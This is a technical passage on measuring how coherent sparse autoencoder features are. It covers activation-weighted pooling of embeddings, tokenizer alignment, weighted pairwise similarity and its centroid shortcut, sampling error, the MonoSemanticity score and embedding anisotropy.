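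Plain averaging suits features that track a passage's topic. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains SAEs on the mean of the subject model's vectors over a span of text to find higher-level features. The intuition is that token-specific details vary across the span and largely cancel out, while whatever persists remains. Averaging an embedding model's vectors probably works similarly. This helps with a feature about seafaring, but not with one about number words, because the words it responds to are among the details that cancel out.

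Both scores are therefore worth calculating, since the plain average takes almost no extra compute once the token vectors exist. A feature that scores well above baseline only with weighting probably responds to particular words, while one that does so only without weighting probably responds to the topic. Reporting whichever score is higher would be a mistake unless the baseline is also the higher of its two scores, because the maximum of two noisy numbers tends to be too high.

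### Matching the two tokenizers

The activations are for the subject model's tokens and the vectors are for the embedding model's, and the two models usually split text differently. One may split *lighthouse* into *light* and *house* while the other keeps it whole. But both sets of tokens cover the same characters, and many tokenizers can return each token's start and end positions in the original text. These character offsets can be used to transfer the activations to the embedding model's tokens.

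Suppose subject token s has activation aₛ and covers ℓₛ characters, of which oₛₜ also belong to embedding token t. The embedding token then receives

$$b_t = \sum_s a_s \, \frac{o_{st}}{\ell_s}$$

This divides each activation among the embedding tokens in proportion to the characters they share with the subject token. If the subject tokens *light* and *house* have activations of 1 and 7, the embedding token *lighthouse* receives 8. If the subject token *unbelievable* has an activation of 6 and the embedding model splits it into *un*, *believ* and *able*, the pieces receive 1, 3 and 2, which keeps the word's total weight at 6.

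A simpler rule gives each embedding token the largest activation it overlaps. It would give each piece of *unbelievable* the full 6, for a total of 18, so the word would count three times as much only because the embedding model's tokenizer splits it into three pieces. Another option is to work with whole words, as Tehenan and colleagues do by merging the vectors of a word's pieces into one before analysing it.

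There are a few traps:

- Some subject models attach the space before a word to the token, while some embedding models drop it. Leaving spaces out of the character counts avoids losing part of the activation.
- The marker tokens that an embedding model adds at the start and end of a text cover no characters, so they get no weight here. A plain average may include them.
- Some embedding models expect an instruction before the text, which shifts every offset by the length of the instruction.

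Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem in *Late Chunking*. Their method runs a long document through an embedding model and then averages the token vectors within each chunk of the document. It finds each chunk's token boundaries by adding up the character lengths of successive tokens until the total reaches the chunk's length. An error of one token hardly matters there, since a chunk in their main experiments is about 256 tokens or five sentences long.

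An alignment error of one token matters a great deal when a single token has most of the weight. If the activations in windows A and B shift one place to the right, from 0, 6, 2, 0 to 0, 0, 6, 2, the pooled vectors point along (6, 8) and (6, −8), and their cosine falls from 0.88 to −0.28. The output would not reveal the error, because −0.28 is an ordinary cosine value. To catch it quickly, one can print the embedding token with the highest weight in about twenty windows and check that it is part of the word on which the feature fired.

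### How sharply to weight

Weighting tokens by their raw activations is the p = 1 case of a more general rule, which sets wₜ = aₜᵖ on active tokens and 0 elsewhere. Raising p above 1 concentrates the weight on the strongest tokens, until only the peak counts as p → ∞. Lowering p below 1 spreads the weight more evenly, and at p = 0 every active token counts equally. The table applies these rules to the two examples.

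| Weights | A and B (shared words) | C and D (shared topic) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all tokens | −0.38 | 0.88 |
| Equal on active tokens | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Square root of activation | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Activation | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Square of activation | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Peak token only | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Sharper weights steadily raise the cosine for the word feature and lower it for the topic feature, so no power p is best for both. Researchers should use the same p for every feature and for the baseline, because tuning it for each feature would amount to choosing the result.

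Peak-only pooling is simple and needs no decision about weak activations, but it reduces a phrase to one of its words. In EleutherAI's example of a feature for idioms, the marks cover all of "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". If the peaks fall on *moon* and *home*, the method compares only those two token vectors, and the rest of each idiom affects the score only through whatever context the vectors contain. The score also depends heavily on small differences in activation, because they can determine which token is used.

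Weighting all active tokens equally has the opposite weakness, because a barely active token counts as much as the peak. Consider a 32-token window where one token has an activation of 6 and 20 others have 0.5. With equal weights, the weak tokens hold 95% of the total weight. Weighting by raw activation reduces their share only to 10/16, or about 63%, while weighting by squared activation reduces it to 5/41, or about 12%.

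Another way to remove weak activations is to set any activation below a threshold to zero. A threshold of a fifth of the window's peak, for example, removes the 20 weak tokens. EleutherAI uses an optional threshold when marking text for its explaining model and reports that it helps with features that fire on many tokens. The drawback is that a small change in an activation near the threshold can change the cosine sharply. In windows A and B, the third token has an activation of 2 and the peak is 6, so the token is exactly at a threshold of a third of the peak. The cosine is 0.88 if the token is kept and 1 if it is dropped.

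Gallifant and colleagues found that they could discard most of the information in the exact activations when classifying texts. They added up each feature's activations over a text, then replaced totals above 1 with 1 and all others with 0. Classifiers trained on these binary values did about as well as the best of those trained on only the strongest activations at each token. This is weak support for using simple weights in pooling, because the classifiers combine thousands of features and can work well without much detail about each, while pooling for a single feature relies on that feature's activations alone.

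Raw activations seem a sensible default because they need no extra setting and have a direct meaning in the SAE. A threshold is worth adding for features that fire on a large share of tokens.

The average also weights tokens by the length of their vectors, so a token whose vector is twice as long as another's counts twice as much even when their activations are equal. Rescaling every token vector to length 1 removes this effect, and in the example it raises the cosine between A and B from 0.88 to 0.93. But an embedding model trained with plain averaging can learn to give unimportant tokens short vectors, so rescaling may discard useful information. Either choice is defensible as long as the baseline uses it too.

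### Weighted averages in sentence embedding

Weighted averages of word vectors are older than SAEs. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, gave common words less weight than rare ones. In the notation of Hacklines' *Paper Summary*, with c in place of a for the constant, a word w that makes up a share p(w) of the corpus has the weight

$$\frac{c}{c + p(w)}$$

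If c is 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of the corpus, as *the* might, has a weight of about 0.02. A word that occurs twice in a million words has a weight of almost 1, about 50 times as much. The method then finds the direction along which the sentence vectors vary most and removes it from each of them. Arora and colleagues report that the weighting improves performance on textual similarity tasks by about 10% to 30%, and that the method beat more sophisticated trained networks. The weighting still does better than a plain average if that direction is also removed from the plain average, but by a smaller margin.

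This shows that changing the weights can improve cosine comparisons without retraining. But each word had the same vector wherever it appeared, and the weights depended only on the word, whereas activation weights depend on the feature. If a feature fires on *the*, activation weighting gives *the* a high weight, which is right for this purpose. Frequency weighting would give it a low one.

The comparison also suggests using frequency weights as a control. Many features fire mostly on content words, so activation weighting often removes *the*, *of* and *and* from the average, and some of its benefit might come from this alone. If frequency weights raised within-feature similarity relative to the baseline by just as much, the activations would add nothing.

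Muennighoff weights tokens by position. In a GPT-style model, each token's vector can draw only on the text before it, and so only the last token has access to the whole sentence. Muennighoff therefore gives later tokens more weight. In a text of S tokens, the weight of token i is

$$w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{S} j}$$

For four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. After fine-tuning, this weighting did better than both a plain average and the last token alone in a model with 125 million parameters. Its lead over the plain average was larger in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

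The best weights therefore depend on how the embedding model computes its token vectors. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, the vector of a token in the middle of a window can reflect the words on both sides. In a GPT-style model, it can reflect only the words up to that token, so the vector for *bank* in "the bank of the river" is unaffected by *river*. This restriction might still be an advantage when scoring SAE features, because most subject models share it.

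### Token vectors already contain their context

Activation-weighted pooling doesn't isolate the firing word. Late chunking, a special case of the formula with weights of 1 inside the chunk and 0 outside, shows this clearly. Günther and colleagues compared the embedding of the word "Berlin" with embeddings of three sentences from the opening of Wikipedia's article on the city. They first embedded each sentence alone, then embedded the text together and averaged only the token vectors from each sentence.

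| Sentence | Embedded alone | Embedded in context |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital and largest city… | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants… | 0.708 | 0.825 |
| The city is also one of the states… | 0.754 | 0.850 |

The last two sentences don't contain the word "Berlin", but their similarity to it rose because their token vectors contained information from the first sentence. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on searching legal documents, gives the same explanation for why a chunk's vector includes information from the rest of the document.

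When a feature fires on *however*, the vector at *however* also contains some information about the surrounding passage. Suppose the vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length, one for the word and one for the passage. Two such vectors from unrelated passages would have a cosine of 0.5, even if the feature responds only to the word. In the example with windows A and B, the peak tokens had a cosine of 1 because their vectors were identical, which will rarely be true of real token vectors.

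The context is also useful because it separates the two senses of a word like *bank*, so a researcher can't remove the passage's influence completely without losing that evidence.

The researcher can control how much context affects the vectors. The embedding model can process only the window or the whole document, regardless of which tokens are averaged afterwards. As with window length, more text helps with distant references, such as *its* in the article on Berlin, but makes a feature for a word or a point of grammar harder to recognise.

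The token vectors do retain information about the word itself. Tehenan and colleagues took 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, and trained simple classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from its token vector. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, accuracy was 0.89 with a linear classifier and 0.94 with a non-linear one. The cosine may not reflect this information, because it weights every dimension equally, while a classifier can learn which dimensions hold the part of speech and ignore the others.

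In Sentence-BERT, Reimers and Gurevych found that averaging BERT's token vectors without further training worked worse than averaging word vectors when sentences were compared by cosine, but better when the averages were fed to classifiers, with an average accuracy of 84.9% against 81.5%. They attribute the reversal to the classifier's freedom to weight the dimensions. A feature that responds to adjectives might therefore score poorly by cosine even though its token vectors clearly encode that the words are adjectives.

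### A pooling rule the model was not trained with

Training usually adjusts an embedding model so that its *pooled* vectors are comparable, without directly constraining the individual token vectors. Suppose one text has token vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and another has the same two in the opposite order. Both texts average to (1, 1), so their cosine is 1 and training has nothing to correct. But if the feature fires on the first token of each text, comparing only those tokens means comparing (3, 1) with (−1, 1), whose cosine is −0.45.

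Reimers and Gurevych showed how much training can adapt a model to its pooling rule. They tried the plain average, the largest value in each dimension, and the vector of BERT's start marker. Before any training for sentence similarity, the plain average had a rank correlation of 0.46 with human labels on a standard benchmark, and the start marker only 0.17. They nearly closed this gap by training a separate model under each rule on labelled sentence pairs from other datasets. On the benchmark's development set, the plain average then reached 0.81, the start marker 0.80 and the largest value 0.79.

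The choice of rule mattered more for models trained on the benchmark's own similarity scores. The plain average and the start marker both reached 0.87, but the largest value reached only 0.70. In all these comparisons, each trained model used the rule it had been trained with, so the results don't show what happens when a model is trained with one rule and then used with another, as in activation-weighted pooling.

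Late chunking does make such a switch, though a milder one, because it averages only part of a text's token vectors. Günther and colleagues applied it without retraining to three embedding models on four search datasets. Embedding each 256-token chunk separately gave an average score of 52.2 out of 100 for ranking relevant documents, and late chunking raised it to 54.0. With five-sentence chunks, the score rose from 52.4 to 54.3. The scores should have fallen if averaging only part of the token vectors had made them unusable.

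This is encouraging, but an average over 256 tokens is much closer to what the models were trained on than an average dominated by one or two tokens, where the quirks of individual token vectors can't cancel out as they can over hundreds. Günther and colleagues warn that models trained with plain averages over longer texts might not suit late chunking. They propose further training in which the average covers only the part of a document that answers a question. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) also trains embedding models to improve on late chunking done without extra training.

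An embedding model trained with a plain average is the safest choice, because every token vector at least contributed to the average during training. If a model uses only its start marker or its last token, there is less reason to trust the other token vectors. A commercial service that returns only the finished vector can't be used.

A researcher could test the method without an SAE by collecting sentences that use an ambiguous word, such as *bank*, *plate* or *sentence*, in known senses. With all the weight on that word, pairs of sentences that use it in the same sense should have higher cosines than pairs that use it in different senses. Repeating the test with the weight spread over two or three words would show how concentrated the weights can be before the comparison becomes unreliable. If an embedding model fails this test, there is little reason to trust its weighted vectors for features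 whose meanings are unknown.

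## Averaging similarity within a feature

Once each window has a vector, the within-feature similarity is the average cosine over all distinct pairs of the feature's windows. A feature with 20 windows has 190 pairs, and one with 1,000 windows has 499,500. The average depends on how much each pair counts, and it can be unreliable when a few windows hold most of the weight.

### Plain and weighted averages

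Let uᵢ be the vector of window i, rescaled to length 1, so that the cosine sᵢⱼ of two windows is the dot product of uᵢ and uⱼ. For n windows, the plain average is

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}$$

The sum leaves out each window's comparison with itself, which always gives 1. Including it would favour features with few windows. For three windows whose similarities to each other average 0.40, it would raise the score to 0.60.

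*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) uses the plain average to screen the neurons of an image network. It takes the 20 images that activate a neuron most, embeds them with CLIP (a model that places images and captions in one space) and averages their cosine similarities. The 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer were then tested further, and language models judged that an explanation fitted about 83% of the images. The test included only these neurons, so it doesn't show whether lower-scoring ones would have done worse.

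A plain average counts a window where the feature barely fires as much as one where it fires hardest. The weighted form gives each pair the product of its two windows' weights:

$$S_w = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j}$$

This average is the expected cosine between two different windows drawn at random, where the probability of drawing a pair is proportional to the product of the two windows' weights. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the average, so features with different activation scales need no adjustment.

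Suppose a feature has three windows with activations of 10, 8 and 2, where the first two windows are similar and the third resembles neither.

| Pair | Cosine | Product of activations | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 80 | 69% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 20 | 17% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 16 | 14% |

The plain average is 1.2/3 = 0.40. The weighted average is (64 + 4 + 3.2)/116 ≈ 0.61, because more than two thirds of the weight falls on the one similar pair.

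A text window contains many tokens, so its weight could be the feature's peak activation or its total activation over the window. The total favours windows where the feature fires weakly on many tokens. For example, a window with a single activation of 6 has a weight of 6 under either rule, but a window with ten activations of 1 has a weight of 1 under the peak rule and 10 under the total. The peak is a better fit when the researcher chose the windows by their peak activations.

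### A shortcut through the centroid

Nobody has to compute the pairs one by one. Add up the weighted vectors and take the squared length of the sum. Multiplying out gives one term for each window paired with itself and one for each ordered pair of different windows:

$$\left\|\sum_i w_i u_i\right\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j s_{ij}$$

The self-terms are just wᵢ² because each vector has length 1. The squared sum of the weights splits up in the same way, with 1 in place of every cosine. Subtracting the self-terms from both leaves the numerator and denominator of the weighted average:

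$$S_w = \frac{\left\|\sum_i w_i u_i\right\|^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the squared length is 310.4, the squared weights add up to 168, and the squared sum of the weights is 400. The score is (310.4 − 168)/(400 − 168) = 142.4/232 ≈ 0.61, as before.

The shortcut saves more computation as the number of windows grows. For 20 windows, it replaces 190 dot products with 20 vector additions, which hardly matters. For 1,000 windows, it takes about 500 times less computation. The program also doesn't have to hold all of a feature's windows in memory. It can read the corpus once and keep three running totals for each feature: the weighted sum of vectors, the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares. With embeddings of 384 numbers, that makes 386 numbers per feature. For the 12 million live features in the largest dictionary of Templeton and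 colleagues, the totals take up about 19 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer.

If the researcher embeds whole windows, every feature that fires in a window can use the same vector. Activation-weighted pooling requires a separate vector for each feature in the window, but the embedding model still runs only once per window, and the averaging that follows takes little compute. Storing the totals in high precision limits rounding error when a single window holds almost all the weight, because the formula then subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

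Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight gives the weighted centroid, c, which is the average position of the feature's windows:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i w_i u_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The centroid is useful because it summarises the feature as one vector. Sorting windows by their cosine with the centroid shows which are typical and which are outliers. In the example, the three cosines are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.32. A researcher can also embed a phrase such as "maritime navigation" and look for the features with the nearest centroids, or look for pairs of features whose centroids almost coincide and which may be duplicates. The dot product of two features' centroids, before any rescaling, is the weighted average cosine between the windows of one and the windows of the other.

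The summary is useful only if the windows are similar in content. If a feature fires on both knitting patterns and court reports, its centroid lies between their embeddings and may not be close to any actual passage.

### How many windows the score rests on

Weighting reduces the amount of evidence behind a score, since windows with little weight contribute little. The effective sample size measures what is left:

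$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective number of windows, (Σw)²/Σw², equals n when all n weights are equal and approaches 1 as one weight becomes much larger than the rest. For weights equal to activations of 10, 8 and 2, it is 400/168 ≈ 2.4.

The effect can be severe because activations are often heavy-tailed. Suppose a feature has 20 windows, one with an activation of 100 and nineteen with activations of 5. The effective sample size is only 3.6. Pairs that include the strongest window get 69% of the weight, so the score mostly measures how similar the other passages are to that one. If that passage is unusual, a coherent feature will look incoherent. Taking the square root of the activations before weighting raises the effective sample size to about 14, but also gives weak windows more influence.

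Effective sample size also links the score to the centroid:

$$S_w = \frac{\|c\|^2 - 1/n_{\text{eff}}}{1 - 1/n_{\text{eff}}}$$

Some programs may use the squared length of the centroid as a coherence score because it is easy to compute. It is close to the average similarity when there are many windows of similar weight, but too high when there are few. In the example, the squared length is 0.78, while the average similarity is 0.61. Even for three equally weighted windows whose cosines with each other are all zero, the squared length would be 0.33.

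The score also can't be lower than −1/(n_eff − 1), because the squared length in the formula can't be negative. The average similarity of a thousand equally weighted windows can't be much below zero, because their embeddings can't all point away from one another. A clearly negative score therefore suggests that very few windows have most of the weight.

### Sampling error

A different sample of windows would give a somewhat different score. It is tempting to estimate the error by treating the 190 pairs from 20 windows as 190 separate observations. They aren't, because each window takes part in 19 pairs, and one unusual window shifts all of them together. For the plain average over n independently chosen windows, the squared standard error is

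$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\left[2(n-2)\,\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\right]$$

Here σ₂ is the standard deviation of the cosine across pairs, and σ₁ is the standard deviation, across windows, of a window's average cosine with the rest of the feature's text. Suppose σ₂ is 0.2 and σ₁ is 0.1. With 20 windows, the standard error is about 0.046, but treating the pairs as independent would understate it as 0.015. With 80 windows, the standard error falls to 0.022. A gap of 0.05 between two features, each scored on 20 windows, is therefore little evidence of a real difference. For weighted scores, replacing n with n_eff gives a rough estimate of the error.

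Bootstrapping avoids the formula. The researcher draws n windows with replacement from the feature's n windows, computes the score, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The researcher must draw windows rather than pairs, for the reason above. Some windows will usually be drawn more than once, and a window compared with its own copy has a cosine of 1. With 20 windows, about one pair in 20 would match a window with its copy, enough to raise a true score of 0.30 to about 0.335. To prevent this, the researcher multiplies each window's weight by the number of times it was drawn and uses the new weights in the usual formula for the score, which already leaves out self-comparisons.

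The three-window example has 27 possible draws. Three contain only one distinct window and give no score. Of the other 24, six contain all three windows and score 0.61, six contain only the two strong windows and score 0.80, and twelve contain the weak window and one strong window and score 0.20. Because the scores range from 0.20 to 0.80, the result is too uncertain to use, whatever the average.

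If several windows come from one document, the bootstrap should resample whole documents. If the windows are a feature's top 20, the bootstrap shows only how much the score depends on particular windows. It can't show what the top 20 in another corpus would look like, so a better check on a ranking of features is to split the corpus in half, select the top windows separately in each half, and compare the two sets of scores.

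There is little published evidence on how large these errors are. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, tested the stability of a related score for images. They replaced the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings with the overlap between the sets of SAE features active on the images, partly because cosine scores depend on the choice of embedding model. For each feature, they averaged this overlap over at most 1,000 randomly sampled pairs. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was on the order of 0.00001.

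That figure is almost certainly the average over a whole dictionary, because for one feature scored on 1,000 pairs, the overlap would have to vary by only about 0.0003 from pair to pair. The test also drew new pairs from the same images each time, so it shows that 1,000 pairs are plenty for comparing dictionaries on a fixed set of images, but not how much one feature's score would change with new images.

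### The MonoSemanticity score

The best-developed score of this weighted kind comes from work on images. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues trained SAEs on the internal activity of CLIP and similar models and defined a MonoSemanticity score (MS) for each feature. They weighted the images instead of taking a fixed number of top ones because features differ in how specialised they are, which makes any single cut-off hard to justify. They compute the score on a large and varied set of N images that the SAE did not see in training, using the following steps.

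1. Record the feature's activation aₙ on each image n.
2. Rescale the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde{a}_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}$$

3. For each pair of images, multiply the two rescaled activations to get the pair's relevance, rₙₘ.
4. Embed each image with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and take the cosine sₙₘ for each pair.
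5. Average the cosines, weighted by relevance:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} r_{nm}\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} r_{nm}}$$

This is the same weighted average as above, but over images instead of windows, so the centroid shortcut also applies here. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 50,000 validation images, so the shortcut replaces 1.25 billion pairwise comparisons per feature with 50,000 vector additions.

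The rescaling doesn't change the score of a typical SAE feature, because the feature's lowest activation is already 0 and dividing by the maximum cancels out. But it would distort the score if someone used it on text and included only the active windows. In the three-window example, activations of 10, 8 and 2 would become 1, 0.75 and 0. The weakest window would no longer count, and the score would rise from 0.61 to 0.80.

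Rescaling also matters for CLIP's original neurons, which Pach and colleagues score for comparison. These take negative as well as positive values on most images, so an image in the middle of a neuron's range gets a weight of around 0.5. If 100 images have a weight of 1 and the other 49,900 have 0.5, the 100 strongest account for only 0.4% of the total weight. The neuron's score is then close to the average similarity of all the images, regardless of what the strongest ones have in common. The published figures fit this well, as neurons in CLIP's last layer have an average score of 0.0135, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002 across neurons.

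Pach and colleagues report that about 90% of features score higher than the original neurons, even when the SAE has no more features than the layer has neurons. They attribute this to the SAE separating concepts better. But some of the gap, perhaps much of it, must come from features being zero on most images while neurons are not. A fairer comparison would set the neurons' negative values to zero, or score both features and neurons on their top images.

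### A misprint in the formula

Anyone who implements the score from an earlier version of the paper will get very different numbers. There, the last step divides by the number of pairs instead of by the total relevance:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n \neq m} r_{nm}\, s_{nm}$$

If a feature fires on 1% of the images, it fires on both images in only about one pair in 10,000. Every other pair has a relevance of zero. Neither relevance nor cosine similarity can exceed 1, so the feature could score at most about 0.0001, even if all the images it fires on were identical. Yet the same version reports scores close to 1.

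The final version, published at NeurIPS 2025, divides by the total relevance. The table of best scores for CLIP is the same in both versions, so Pach and colleagues evidently corrected the formula and not the calculations. Other results in the earlier version also suggest that its scores were calculated with the corrected formula. The original neurons average 0.48 when CLIP embeddings are used in place of DINOv2. Filus and Pokuciński measured an average cosine of 0.52 between CLIP embeddings of images from a smaller ImageNet collection. To reach 0.48 under the old formula, the average relevance would have to be above 0.9, with nearly every image near the neuron's maximum. Under the corrected formula, 0.48 is about what we would expect from an average over all pairs.

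### Agreement with people

Pach and colleagues tested the score with 71 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each of the 1,000 questions showed two grids, each containing the 16 top-activating images of one unit. Workers chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer was used. The researchers picked the units at random from CLIP's last layer and from three SAEs, two trained on CLIP and one on SigLIP, a similar model.

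The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement rose steadily with the difference between the two scores, from 56.6% when they differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (The earlier version gives 79.0% overall, with a rise from 55.7% to 93.5%.)

The overall agreement figure gives equal weight to each band of score differences, from 0–0.1 up to 0.8–0.9, but pairs with a large difference are much rarer in an ordinary dictionary. In one SAE from the study, feature scores average 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.19. If these scores were roughly normally distributed, two features chosen at random would differ by about 0.2 on average. People agreed with the score on 66% of pairs that differed by 0.1 to 0.2, and on 71% of those that differed by 0.2 to 0.3, so agreement on a typical pair is probably nearer 70%. They agreed on 56.6% of the 126 pairs closest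 in score, which random guessing could also produce.

The workers saw images from ImageNet's training set, while the scores came from the separate validation set, so the scores predicted judgements about images that weren't used to compute them. The scores agreed with the workers on about 81% of the 1,000 pairs with either DINOv2 or CLIP as the embedding model.

Workers were asked which set looks more similar, and the score also computes visual similarity, so their agreement with it is only limited evidence that the score measures whether a unit has one meaning. A unit that fires on red objects of every kind has one meaning, but the images in its grid may well look less alike than those in a grid of koalas and teddy bears, and workers who followed the instruction would probably pick the koalas and teddy bears.

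### Wider and sparser dictionaries

Pach and colleagues used the score to compare SAEs of different widths. The table shows results for Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer of CLIP, which outputs 768 numbers. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, so its first features have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. The third column is an estimate based on each SAE keeping about 20 features active per image, which gives about a million activations over 50,000 images to divide among all the features.

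| Width | Features | Active images per feature | Best score | Mean score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 768 | 1,302 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| ×2 | 1,536 | 651 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| ×4 | 3,072 | 326 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| ×8 | 6,144 | 163 | 0.93 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| ×16 | 12,288 | 81 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| ×64 | 49,152 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The best score tends to rise with width and reaches 1.00 at the largest width, for every layer and both types of SAE tested. Pach and colleagues take this as evidence that wider dictionaries find more monosemantic features. But scores across the whole dictionary rise only up to a width of ×4 and then fall, and at ×64 they are lower than at ×1. The number of features above any given score still grows with width, because the dictionary grows much faster than the share of features above that score shrinks.

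The scores of 1.00 probably belong to features active on very few images, rather than to perfectly monosemantic features. A feature that fires on two images has only one pair, so the activations cancel out and its score is the cosine similarity of those two images. If the images are near-copies, the score is 1.00. At ×64, the average feature fires on only about 20 images, and since some features fire far more often than others, many must fire on only a few.

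The worst scores support this explanation because they fall as the best scores rise, as we'd expect if each score is based on fewer images and is therefore noisier. Given the floor derived above, a score of −0.12 is possible only when the effective sample size is below ten. The best scores are also erratic in places. In the Matryoshka SAEs on layer 11, the best score is 1.00 at ×8, 0.89 at ×16 and 1.00 again at ×64, which may mean that it depends on a single feature that scored high by chance. The highest of 49,152 noisy scores will also usually exceed the highest of 768, even if the features are no better.

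This is still an inference, because a wide dictionary may also contain features for very specific subjects, such as close-up portraits of koalas, whose scores should be near 1. Reporting each feature's effective sample size beside its score would distinguish the two cases. Until then, the mean is a safer guide to the effect of width than the maximum, but it depends on how features active on fewer than two images are counted. These features have no pairs to average, so the formula divides zero by zero. Counting them as 0, rather than leaving them out, would lower the mean of a wide dictionary.

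Sparsity had a clearer effect. Allowing fewer active features per image raised scores across the dictionary but worsened reconstruction. The SAE reproduced 74.9% of the variance in CLIP's activity with 50 active features, 66.8% with 20, and 31.3% with one. An SAE could therefore score higher on coherence while failing to reproduce most of the variance, so a comparison between dictionaries should report both coherence and reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs showed a smaller version of this trade-off. They scored higher than the standard design at most widths, but reproduced about 2 or 3 percentage points less of the variance.

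Broad features score lower than narrow ones. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, with five nested groups of features sized to match levels of the species taxonomy, from kingdoms down to families. The average score was 0.06 in the broadest group and 0.24 in the last. A feature for "animal" has one meaning, but photographs of animals vary far more than photographs of one family of beetles. Ranking features by this score therefore favours specific ones, and part of the gain from ×1 to ×4 may reflect narrower subjects.

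### Beyond images

The formula works for anything that has an activation and a vector. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) applies it to Amazon fashion products instead of images. The paper's recommender learns a vector of 20 numbers for each product from customers' interactions with it, and an SAE splits these vectors into 50 features.

Two choices by Alfasi and colleagues weaken the score as evidence. They measure similarity with the same product vectors that the SAE decomposes, so a feature's products look somewhat alike by construction. The same would happen if text were compared using the subject model's own token vectors. Pach and colleagues used a more independent measure, based on DINOv2. Alfasi and colleagues also tuned their SAEs to maximise the average score, so a high average can't serve as a check on the result.

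Pach and colleagues leave the extension to text as future work, noting that a word needs surrounding context to make its meaning clear, while an image can activate a feature without context. Each image in their main experiments also has exactly one activation and one embedding, so they didn't have to choose a window length, a pooling rule or a way to combine many activations into one weight. Their formula can be applied to text unchanged, but the judgements that support it are all about photographs.

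## Correcting for the embedding model and for chance

Whether a within-feature similarity of 0.5 is a good score depends on the embedding model. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, embedded texts for about 2,000 SAE features of the language model Qwen3.6-27B. Texts for different features had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 to 0.49 under the embedding model bge-small, but only 0.04 to 0.07 under all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet for short). A feature whose windows average 0.5 therefore scores barely above unrelated text under bge-small, but far above it under mpnet.

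### Why unrelated texts look similar

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. Following Ethayarajh, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) defines it as the expected cosine of randomly sampled pairs of token vectors. Researchers usually estimate it by averaging over many random pairs, and *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) uses 100,000. If a vector's components were independent and centred on zero, the expected cosine would be close to zero. With 384 components, most pairs would have a cosine within 0.1 of zero.

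The simplest source of anisotropy is a component that all the vectors share. Suppose each window's vector has length 1 and combines a fixed direction m with a part rᵢ of its own, perpendicular to m, where m and rᵢ also have length 1:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\, m + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; r_i$$

The cosine of two windows is then

$$u_i \cdot u_j = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\, r_i \cdot r_j$$

The shared part multiplies every cosine by 1 − α, which shrinks the differences between them, and then adds α. For two related windows whose own parts have a cosine of 0.5, the full cosine is 0.735 if α is 0.47 and 0.525 if α is 0.05. For unrelated windows, whose own parts are perpendicular, the full cosine is α.

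Sometimes the shared part is concentrated in a few dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* splits the cosine into one contribution per dimension and finds that a small number of "rogue" dimensions dominate it in the language models it examines. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101 ≈ 0.99, all from the first dimension.

Contrastive training doesn't necessarily remove the offset. In the loss given earlier, adding the same constant to every similarity multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the loss doesn't change. Training pushes matching texts to score higher than mismatched ones, but it doesn't directly push the similarity between unrelated texts to zero.

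### The same effect in image scores

Filus and Pokuciński measured the mean cosine similarity between images under three models that they also used to score SAE features. It was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model of images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3, which learns from images alone. The activation-weighted similarity scores were also highest for CLIP and lowest for DINOv3.

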